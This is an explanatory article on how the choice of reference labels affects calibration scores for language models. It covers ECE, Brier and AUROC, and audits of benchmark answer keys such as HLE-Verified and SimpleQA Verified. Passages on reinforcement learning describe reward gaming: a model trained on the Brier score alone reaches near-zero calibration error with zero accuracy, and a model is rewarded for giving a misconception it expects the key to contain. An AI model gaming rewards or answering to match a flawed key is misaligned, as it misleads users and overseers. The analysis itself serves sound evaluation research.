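# Choosing ground truth when measuring language model calibration

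## What a calibration score compares

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a language model attaches a probability to each answer, an evaluator can collect the answers it gave a probability of 80% and count how many are correct. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of these answers are correct.

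Calibration is useful because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. If a model's probabilities were trustworthy, a company could send doubtful cases to a human reviewer or a stronger model and let the rest through. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this use as a reason for measuring calibration.

But someone or something has to decide which answers are correct before anyone can count them. A reference label is the answer an evaluation treats as correct, whether or not it is true. Most published calibration scores use reference labels that the evaluators took from someone else.

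### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence means the probability a model gives that its answer is correct. Evaluators obtain it in three ways.

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to use its output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probabilities of the letters A to D can serve directly as confidences. Free-form answers usually span several tokens. For these, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't get a lower confidence merely because it is long.

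Evaluators can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For each question, ConfidenceBench asks for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is correct for a blind guess among four options. This works even with commercial models whose makers do not expose token probabilities.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its replies, and measure how often it gives the same answer. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 replies, so the confidence is 0.6. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use another language model to reduce each reply to a short standard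 form before counting. The confidence therefore depends on a judgement about which answers are equivalent, made before any answer is marked right or wrong.

A calibration score depends on how the model's confidence is measured as well as on the model itself. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that on trivia questions ChatGPT's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for confidence based on agreement among ten replies. Results can also vary widely within one method. Kim and Kang measured confidence by the answer's token probability, across five open models and four question sets. They kept the answers and their marks fixed and changed only the text before the answer. After a bare question, average confidence was 0.149 and the models mostly looked underconfident. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, average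 confidence was 0.732 and the models looked overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

### Scoring ten answers

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 80% was the right confidence for it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that real data generally has this problem, because each case comes with one observed label and the underlying probability stays hidden. They avoid this by creating simulated worlds where they can calculate the probability exactly. With ordinary questions, we can pool answers of similar confidence and compare their average confidence with the share that are correct.

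The table gives an example model's confidence in each of its ten answers, the mark each answer received (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and the squared difference between the two.

| Answer | Group | Confidence | Mark | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | high | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | high | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | high | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | middle | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
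| 6 | middle | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 7 | middle | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| 8 | middle | 0.55 | 0 | 0.3025 |
| 9 | low | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 10 | low | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |

In the high group, the average confidence is 0.90 and three out of four answers are correct, an accuracy of 0.75. The middle group has an average confidence of 0.65 and the same accuracy. The low group has an average confidence of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The high and low groups lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident in those groups, and the middle group lies above it, which means the model is underconfident there.

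Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $B$ is the number of groups, $n_b$ the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. For the ten answers this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15.

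That figure depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all ten answers into one group lowers the ECE to 0.07, because the model's underconfidence in the middle cancels part of its overconfidence elsewhere. Dividing the scale into ten equal steps of 0.1 raises it to 0.30, because most groups then hold a single answer, whose accuracy can only be 0 or 1. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe both problems in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. The problems shrink with thousands of answers but do not vanish, so two papers that group answers differently can report different ECEs for identical data. Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width, while Anthropic's influential *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten groups with equal numbers of predictions.

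The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, needs no groups. It is the average of the last column of the table:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ its mark. The squared differences add up to 1.59, so the score is 0.159. Lower is better. Answer 3, the one confident mistake, accounts for about half the total. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds, with nothing to gain from shading it up or down.

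AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the table, the correct answer has higher confidence in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### Calibration without accuracy

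Six of the ten answers are correct. Suppose a second model gives the same answers, but with 60% confidence in each. All its answers fall into one group with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is zero. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.24, both worse than the first model's. The first model is much more useful for choosing which answers to double-check, even though its ECE is worse.

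Dai and colleagues note more generally that a predictor that always reports the overall frequency of an outcome is calibrated in the ordinary sense but quite uninformative. This is a reason to report the Brier score or AUROC next to ECE. Calibration is still useful, because confidence scores that separate good answers from bad are hard to act on if nobody knows how often answers given 90% confidence are correct.

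Accuracy and well-judged confidence don't always go together in real evaluations either. Among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% correct and a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, because they better judged which of their answers to doubt. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking among four options at random and always stating 25% confidence.

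### Calibration to a label

All of these scores take two columns of numbers as input, and only the confidence column comes from the model. Write $C$ for the model's confidence in its answer and $Y$ for the mark, 1 or 0. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$ that it uses,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = p) = p$$

$Y$ is part of the definition. Nakkiran and colleagues put it in general terms: calibration is a property of a joint distribution of predictions and labels. There is no such thing as the calibration of a model taken alone, and it is more exact to speak of calibration to a source of labels. If $Y_s$ stands for the marks that source $s$ produces, the model is calibrated to $s$ when $P(Y_s = 1 \mid C = p) = p$. It follows that whenever two sources mark different shares of the answers correct at some level of confidence, the model cannot be calibrated to both. (They may disagree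 about individual answers and still yield the same score, provided the disagreements balance out at each level.)

Changing the mark on one answer in the table changes all three scores. Suppose the reference label for question 3 was "Washington" and the model wrote "George Washington, the first US president". An exact-match program marks the answer 0, while a human reader marks it 1. With the reader's mark, the ECE in the same three groups falls from 0.15 to 0.13, the Brier score halves from 0.159 to 0.079, and AUROC rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1, even though the model and its confidences have not changed. A false reference label affects the scores in the same way, by changing the mark an answer gets.

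In practice $Y$ comes from one of these sources, or from a combination of them:

- an answer key, the set of reference labels that the makers of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) publish with it;
- a grader, the rule, person or model that decides whether an answer matches the reference label;
- an annotator majority, the label that most members of a group of people chose for the item;
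- an expert consensus, the answer on which specialists in a field agree;
- a later outcome, the fact itself once events have settled it.

Papers on calibration often write $Y$ as if it were the truth. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the gold-standard label its own symbol, $Y^*$, and defines it as the label most annotators chose. Kim and Kang likewise list the rule for correctness among the choices that a report of model confidence should state.

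### The first reports of calibrated models

The belief that language models are naturally well calibrated comes largely from two publications, from 2022 and 2023, that both relied on answer keys. They concern pretrained (or base) models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. The assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

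Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their multiple-choice questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks; MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects; TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension; and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each option letter, and used each benchmark's answer key to determine the correct option. The largest models came close to the diagonal on all five benchmarks, and calibration generally improved with size.

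Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, and much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. For free answers, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would correctly answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They judged correctness by drawing 30 answers per question and comparing each one, as a string of characters, with the reference answer. The predictions were very well calibrated on TriviaQA but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of question.

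The other publication is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes two reliability diagrams for a subset of MMLU. Confidence again comes from the probabilities of the options A to D, and correctness from the answer key. The report describes the pretrained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated", but the diagram for the post-trained version shows much worse calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar decline in a post-trained model of their own, but could largely correct it by flattening all the model's probabilities by one fixed amount.

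These models are several generations old, so the findings are best read as history, but later work on base models has found the same basic pattern. In 2025 Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers, using four question sets and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated either. This time the marks depended on a grader as well as an answer key, because a language model reduced the replies to short forms before the researchers compared them with the reference answers.

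The early reports established that a pretrained model's confidence can track how often its choice agrees with a benchmark's key. Whether it also tracks how often the choice is true depends on how accurate the key is, and on whether a model that learned from human writing makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that their analysis does not differentiate between "the truth" and "what humans say".

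## How a wrong label changes the score

A false reference label can make a correct answer count as wrong, or a wrong answer count as correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a correct answer counted as wrong in TriviaQA, whose answer key lists ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. A model correctly answered eight, and exact matching counted it wrong. A wrong answer counts as correct when a model repeats the key's mistake. The effect on a calibration score depends on the balance between these two errors at each level of confidence.

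### Four cases

If every question has exactly one true answer and the grader compares answers with the answer key without error, each answer in a confidence group belongs to one of four cases, whose shares of the group add up to 1.

| The model's answer | The key | Mark | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | $t$ |
| true | false | 0 | $r$ |
| false | false, with the same answer | 1 | $s$ |
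| false | true, or false with a different answer | 0 | $u$ |

The true accuracy of the group is $t + r$. Its apparent accuracy is $t + s$. Subtracting one from the other removes $t$:

$$\text{apparent accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = s - r$$

This holds whatever the reason for the key's errors and however the evaluator measured confidence.

Researchers who study label noise usually express the same relationship using conditional probabilities. If a true answer is marked correct with probability $b$ and a false answer is marked correct with probability $a$, a group with true accuracy $A$ has an apparent accuracy of $bA + a(1 - A)$. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a version of this equation in which the error rates can differ from item to item. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada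 and Futami, 2026) applies it to calibration and notes that a larger test generally does not reduce the bias, because the extra questions have the same rate of label errors.

A key error doesn't change the score if the model is also wrong but gives a different answer, because the model would have been marked wrong anyway. So $r + s$ can't be larger than the share of key errors in the group, and neither can the gap between apparent and true accuracy. Averaged over the groups, the same limit applies to the gap between reported and true ECE. This gives a rough check on published figures. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a reported ECE of 0.20 means the true ECE is at least 0.15, so most of the miscalibration is real. A reported ECE of 0.03 is compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.08.

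### Key errors that fall at random

In the simplest case, errors in the answer key are unrelated to the model or to the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and 900 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. The key is wrong on 50 of the questions. Because 90% of the model's answers are true, we should expect 45 of these errors to fall on true answers, and the model loses a mark for each. The other five fall on questions the model got wrong. Suppose that on one of these, the model's answer matches the key's false answer, so it is marked correct.

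The model therefore gets 900 − 45 + 1 = 856 marks. Here $r$ is 4.5%, $s$ is 0.1% and apparent accuracy is 85.6%. On a reliability diagram the group lies 4.4 points below the diagonal, as it would if the model were overconfident.

Meyer and colleagues found this problem when they tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions. They checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, changed four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's to correct, and dropped one question whose answer is disputed. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet, and both models looked substantially better calibrated. Several of the marking errors came from string matching rather than the answer key, but both kinds of error affect the score in the same way. The sample is small, and because the researchers rechecked only answers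 marked wrong, they could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct.

### Why confident answers suffer most

A lucky match is more likely on some kinds of question than on others. When a model answers freely, there are so many ways of being wrong that a random key error will almost never coincide with the model's own error. With four options, a wrong answer and a wrong key each fall on one of three false options, so they coincide a third of the time if both are random. With two options they always coincide. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the general formula for $k$ options when a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random:

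$$\text{apparent accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}(1-A)$$

The first term counts correct answers that are still marked correct, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. The table applies the formula to an answer key with 5% errors, with the chance of such a match set to zero for open-ended answers.

| True accuracy | Apparent, open answers | Apparent, four options | Apparent, two options |
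|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.8% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

In a multiple-choice test, errors in the answer key don't lower the average score of a model that does no better than chance, because the marks it loses on correct answers are replaced by marks it gains when its wrong answers match a wrong key. The loss grows linearly with accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the model gives almost no wrong answers that could match a wrong key, so it loses a mark for nearly every key error, whatever the test format.

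The distortion looks even worse if we count mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake in a hundred answers, but against this key it appears to make about six. For a model with 50% accuracy on open questions, apparent mistakes rise only from 50 to 52.5 in a hundred. Neural networks also tend to make most of their predictions with high confidence. Nixon and colleagues observe that one or two groups near the top of the confidence scale often contribute most of the ECE, and random key errors distort these groups most.

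Real labelling errors are probably spread less evenly. Menon and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more of them on intrinsically harder items. If models are less confident on those items, wrong labels will affect the most confident answers less than the table suggests. Shared errors can even reverse the effect. If $s$ is larger than $r$, the flawed key makes the model look more accurate than it is.

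### Noise that hides a fault

A flawed key can also make a badly calibrated model look good. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 95% of the time is underconfident by five points. If 5% of the keys are wrong at random and the model's wrong answers almost never match them, its apparent accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and it seems perfectly calibrated. The truly calibrated model from the earlier example seems overconfident, so anyone choosing between the two by ECE would pick the wrong one.

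A signed measure of error is useful because it distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Besides the Brier score, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report a calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The gap is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. A flawed key adds exactly $r - s$ to this gap. If the errors are random and the model does better than chance, $r - s$ is positive, so the flawed key shifts the result towards overconfidence.

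Apparent overconfidence of a few points is therefore weak evidence, because key errors alone could produce it. Apparent underconfidence is stronger evidence, since random key errors would have hidden part of it. In ConfidenceBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Random errors in the answer key can't explain that result, though shared errors could. (In this case there is little reason to suspect either, because the researchers confirmed the answers by calculation or against primary sources.)

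### What the Brier score rewards

As a proper scoring rule, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but the probability in question is that of getting the mark.

Write $q$ for the probability that the answer matches the key and $c$ for the confidence the model reports. With probability $q$ the mark is 1 and the squared difference is $(1-c)^2$. Otherwise the mark is 0 and the squared difference is $c^2$. The expected score is

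$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model cannot change the last term once it has chosen its answer. The term $(c-q)^2$ reaches its minimum of zero when $c = q$. The formula does not include the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose a model is justifiably 99% confident in an answer, but 6% of the answer keys are wrong at random, roughly the rate an audit of MMLU found. The chance of matching the key is 0.99 × 0.94, or about 93%, so reporting 93% gives the best expected score. Reporting the model's actual confidence of 99% gives an expected Brier score of 0.068, while reporting 93% gives 0.065 (lower is better). With true labels, 99% would score better, at 0.010 compared with 0.013 for 93%. These differences are small, but over thousands of questions they can determine which of two otherwise equal models scores better.

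The flawed key also makes the honest model's score almost seven times as high as it would be with true labels. Nearly all of this increase comes from $q(1-q)$, which the model cannot remove by changing its confidence. Brier scores from two benchmarks with different rates of key error are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

Statisticians face the same problem when they verify forecasts against imperfect measurements. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains that no forecast scores better on average under a proper score than the distribution of the recorded data, even if the records are inaccurate. For the same reason, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), noisy records generally favour more spread-out forecasts.

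### Training and choosing models on these scores

In an evaluation, the difference between 99% and 93% affects a ranking. When developers train a model on such a score, the model learns to output 93%. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) analyses classifiers trained on partly wrong labels with a strictly proper loss, which only the exact probability minimises. With unlimited data, the best such classifier outputs the probability of the noisy label. If the errors are spread evenly over the other classes and are not too frequent, the most probable class stays the same, so accuracy is preserved, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated to the true labels. In the paper's small demonstration, a network trained with 20% of its labels flipped still classified 98.4% of clean test cases correctly, compared with 99.2% for one trained on clean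 labels, but it was visibly less certain.

ECE can miss a shift from overconfidence to underconfidence because it ignores the sign of the error. In an experiment in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a text classifier was overconfident by 6.6 points when trained on clean labels and underconfident by 4.6 points when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong, but its ECE only fell from 0.070 to 0.064. This was a single run. The same faulty labels were also used to adjust the probabilities after training, so it isn't clear which step caused the shift.

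That final adjustment can itself make calibration much worse when some labels are wrong. Developers often fit one number, called a temperature, that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities until they agree with a set of labels. Penso fitted temperatures for medical image classifiers using labels that included errors. The errors made the classifiers look overconfident, so the fitted temperature flattened their probabilities too much. On a set of skin images with 5% wrong labels, the adjustment raised ECE on clean test data from 0.015 to 0.041. Hanada and Futami saw the same conflict when they adjusted a model to real annotators' labels for a set of photographs. The model's calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.005 against those labels but grew against the data set's original labels.

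For language models the question is most pressing in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and rewarded it with

$$Y - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is the mark. The first term rewards correct answers and the second is the Brier score with a minus sign. The first term is necessary. When *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards, a model trained on the Brier score alone ended up with an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of zero. It could get a nearly perfect score by giving wrong answers with no confidence in them.

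Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the exact probability that it is correct. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, the method reduced ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correctness. But "correct" in the theorem means matching the reference answer, which the researchers checked on HotpotQA by exact string match, so the 0.03 measures calibration to that check. If the check rejects some true answers, training with this reward lowers the model's confidence accordingly, and the model may also state lower confidence to users whose questions have no answer key.

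*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics training count many valid answers as incorrect, while language models used as judges tend to err the other way and credit wrong solutions. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, such errors do limited harm. In programming experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker wrongly failed 5% of good solutions and wrongly passed 5% of bad ones, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, which makes the feedback pure chance. At error rates below 50%, a good solution still earns more on average than a bad one, so the noise weakens the signal without changing its direction. When the reward also depends on stated confidence, label errors change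 which confidence level earns the best score.

A little underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it still causes problems for anyone who acts on the numbers. Suppose a company sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer, and its model has learned from open questions with 5% random errors in the answer key. The model reports 90% confidence only when its real chance of being right is almost 95%, so people review many answers that should have passed. A threshold of 97% would send every answer to review, because no answer has more than a 95% chance of matching such a key.

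The reward can also change which answer the model gives. If the model states its exact chance $p$ of matching the key, its expected reward under the formula of Damani and colleagues is $p - p(1-p)$, which is $p^2$. Suppose a model is 90% sure of the true answer to a question, but has learned that keys on this subject usually contain a popular misconception, and sees a 60% chance that this key does. Giving the misconception with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Giving the answer it believes earns at most 0.16 on average, and only if it states 40% confidence. If it states its actual 90% confidence, the expected reward is −0.09. The reward favors the misconception only because the model can predict the key's error. Random errors at ordinary rates would leave the true answer as the most likely label.

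## Errors in benchmark answer keys

The early reports of well-calibrated base models relied partly on MMLU, but an audit known as MMLU-Redux found errors in roughly 6% of its questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites the audit as evidence that mistakes in a standard test can change the ranking of models. Mistakes in the answer key also affect measured calibration. If 6% of the key is wrong, a model's true expected calibration error (ECE) can be up to 0.06 higher or lower than the reported figure. If the errors are random, a base model whose points lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram is slightly underconfident.

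MMLU no longer separates the best models, so evaluators have moved to harder tests. One of the most widely used is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. It has 2,500 specialist questions on mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration on it.

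Questions this hard are also hard for the people who write the answer key. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the exam's makers offered a bounty for finding mistakes and had removed every correctly reported error by April 2025. But in July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that announcement as one reason for checking the whole exam.

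### A check of 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba split each item into the question, the final answer and the worked solution published with it. Outside specialists judged each part. Several AI models also attempted the questions eight times each, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted 668 questions without changes. They accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that its wording and answer were sound.

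The second stage dealt with questions that looked faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models generated more, and internal experts chose or combined them into a final version that tested the same thing as the original. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could reliably settle what was correct. The other 689 questions stay in the set as uncertain, each with a note on why it is in doubt and what kind of specialist might resolve it.

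Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in marking, and others changed the question, so the total is not a count of false reference labels.

The researchers sorted the faults into 19 types, of which five concern the question, ten the worked solution and four the answer. Far more of the faulty answers were wrong than were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, nearly all were notation or formatting errors that obscured the meaning, while in physics the most common fault was ambiguous or contradictory wording.

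Some of the corrections look straightforward. One medical question described complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye muscles. The original key located the damage in the reticular formation, and the corrected key locates it in the midbrain, where the nerve originates. A chemistry question had no solution because it gave contradictory molecular masses, which the experts replaced.

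Other corrections are more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the target accepts a token if both are the same model. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because a graphics processor calculates the two sets of probabilities in slightly different ways. The revised answer is "always", which is correct for the algorithm. The original answer could be correct for real hardware, so whether it was an error depends on whether the question was about the algorithm or about running it on real hardware.

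### Lower calibration error, the same confidence

Zhai and colleagues then tested current models on the text-only questions from the old and new versions of the exam. Each model answered every question five times and stated its confidence. HLE's calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. In the table, "revised questions" means only those whose wording or answer changed. All figures are percentages or points out of 100.

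| Model | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
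| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

On the full set, calibration error fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. If the revisions are right, the original exam overstated each model's calibration error by 7 to 10 points, or between an eighth and a fifth of the reported value. No model overtook another in accuracy or calibration error on the full set, although a few ties formed or broke.

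The improvement in calibration on the corrected exam is almost entirely the rise in accuracy counted again, though Zhai and colleagues conclude that the corrected exam gives a more faithful picture of how confidence relates to correctness. When a model is overconfident by a similar amount throughout, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its calibration error plus its accuracy is roughly its average confidence. On the full set, this sum is 78 before correction and 79 after for GPT-5.2, and 79 both times for Claude Opus 4.6. No model's sum changes by more than two points on the full set, or by much more than three on the revised questions.

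The models were therefore about as confident as before, and their calibration error fell because more of their answers were marked correct. Correcting false labels would have this effect, but so would making the questions easier. AUROC would be more informative here because it does not depend on the average level of confidence. It would show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better under the corrected key.

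The rewording makes the comparison harder to interpret. When the experts reworded a question, the models answered a different one the second time, and the results pool these questions with those where only the answer changed. A cleaner test would use only the questions whose wording stayed the same and rescore each model's original answers and confidences against the new key, so that any change in the score would come from the labels.

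Some evidence also suggests that the revised questions are easier than the rest. For five of the seven models, the gain in accuracy on the full set is 26% of the gain on the revised questions, as we would expect if the revised questions make up about 26% of the set and accuracy on the others did not change. On that assumption, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the other questions right and 52% of the revised ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast got about 24% and 43%.

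This could be because the other questions include the 689 uncertain ones, some of whose keys are probably false, and because questions that experts can repair may be easier. But AI models helped to find the faults and proposed some of the repairs, so the new key may also favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The audit doesn't seem to have favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained about as much as its competitors.

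Flawed labels account for only part of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues reported on HLE. Calibration errors remained between 27 and 47 points even on the revised questions, where experts had checked every answer. If the repairs favoured the models' answers, the true errors are larger.

### Can a model notice a flawed question?

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether models are less confident when a question is flawed, by comparing each model's confidence on the questions with faulty wording before and after the repair. Confidence rose for every model, by between about 2 and 11 points. Average confidence over the full set, where most questions had not changed, barely moved. The researchers suggest that low confidence could help find faulty questions.

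A missing condition or a contradiction appears in the prompt, so repairing it plausibly raises the model's confidence. But even an 11-point rise in confidence is small next to the accuracy gains of 30 to 40 points on the revised questions. On the original versions of those questions, GPT-5.2 was right 14% of the time by the old key, yet its accuracy and calibration error add up to 77, about the same as for the whole exam, so it was evidently almost as confident on the flawed questions as on the others.

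Confidence is even less useful for finding a false answer in the key. The model never sees the key during the test, so a false reference label on a clear question can't affect its confidence. The abstract of *HLE-Verified* describes a link between confidence and errors in the question or the answer, but the experiment covers only errors in the question.

### Cleaner benchmarks with different questions

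HLE's makers have since released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond. *AI Model Evaluations*, by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes it as 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, of which 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its overall index in October. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), gives scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model.

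Comparing scores on HLE-Diamond with scores on the original exam would not isolate the effect of key errors, because HLE-Diamond has fewer than half as many questions. A model's calibration could change because the makers corrected an answer or because they dropped the questions on which it was most overconfident. HLE-Verified at least allows a comparison on the same questions.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) show how such changes can cancel out. They cut SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, from 4,326 short factual questions to 1,000. Most of the questions they removed had correct answers. Many were near-duplicates, such as the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Others relied on websites whose owners restrict AI crawlers, or came from topics that the set covered too heavily.

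By the time Haas and colleagues turned to conflicting sources, 1,218 questions were left. They removed 145 of these, about 12%, because the question was ambiguous or because sources disagreed with each other or with the key. They also corrected some answers. After each step they recorded the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a measure called F1 that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Resolving the conflicts raised the score from 54.0 to 56.5. Giving numerical answers an acceptable range raised it to 58.4. (For the longitude of Lilongwe, for example, the key now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.)

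Cleaning had made the benchmark easier, so the researchers dropped 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly. Gemini's score fell back to 55.6, almost the same as its 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the errors in the key had made no difference.

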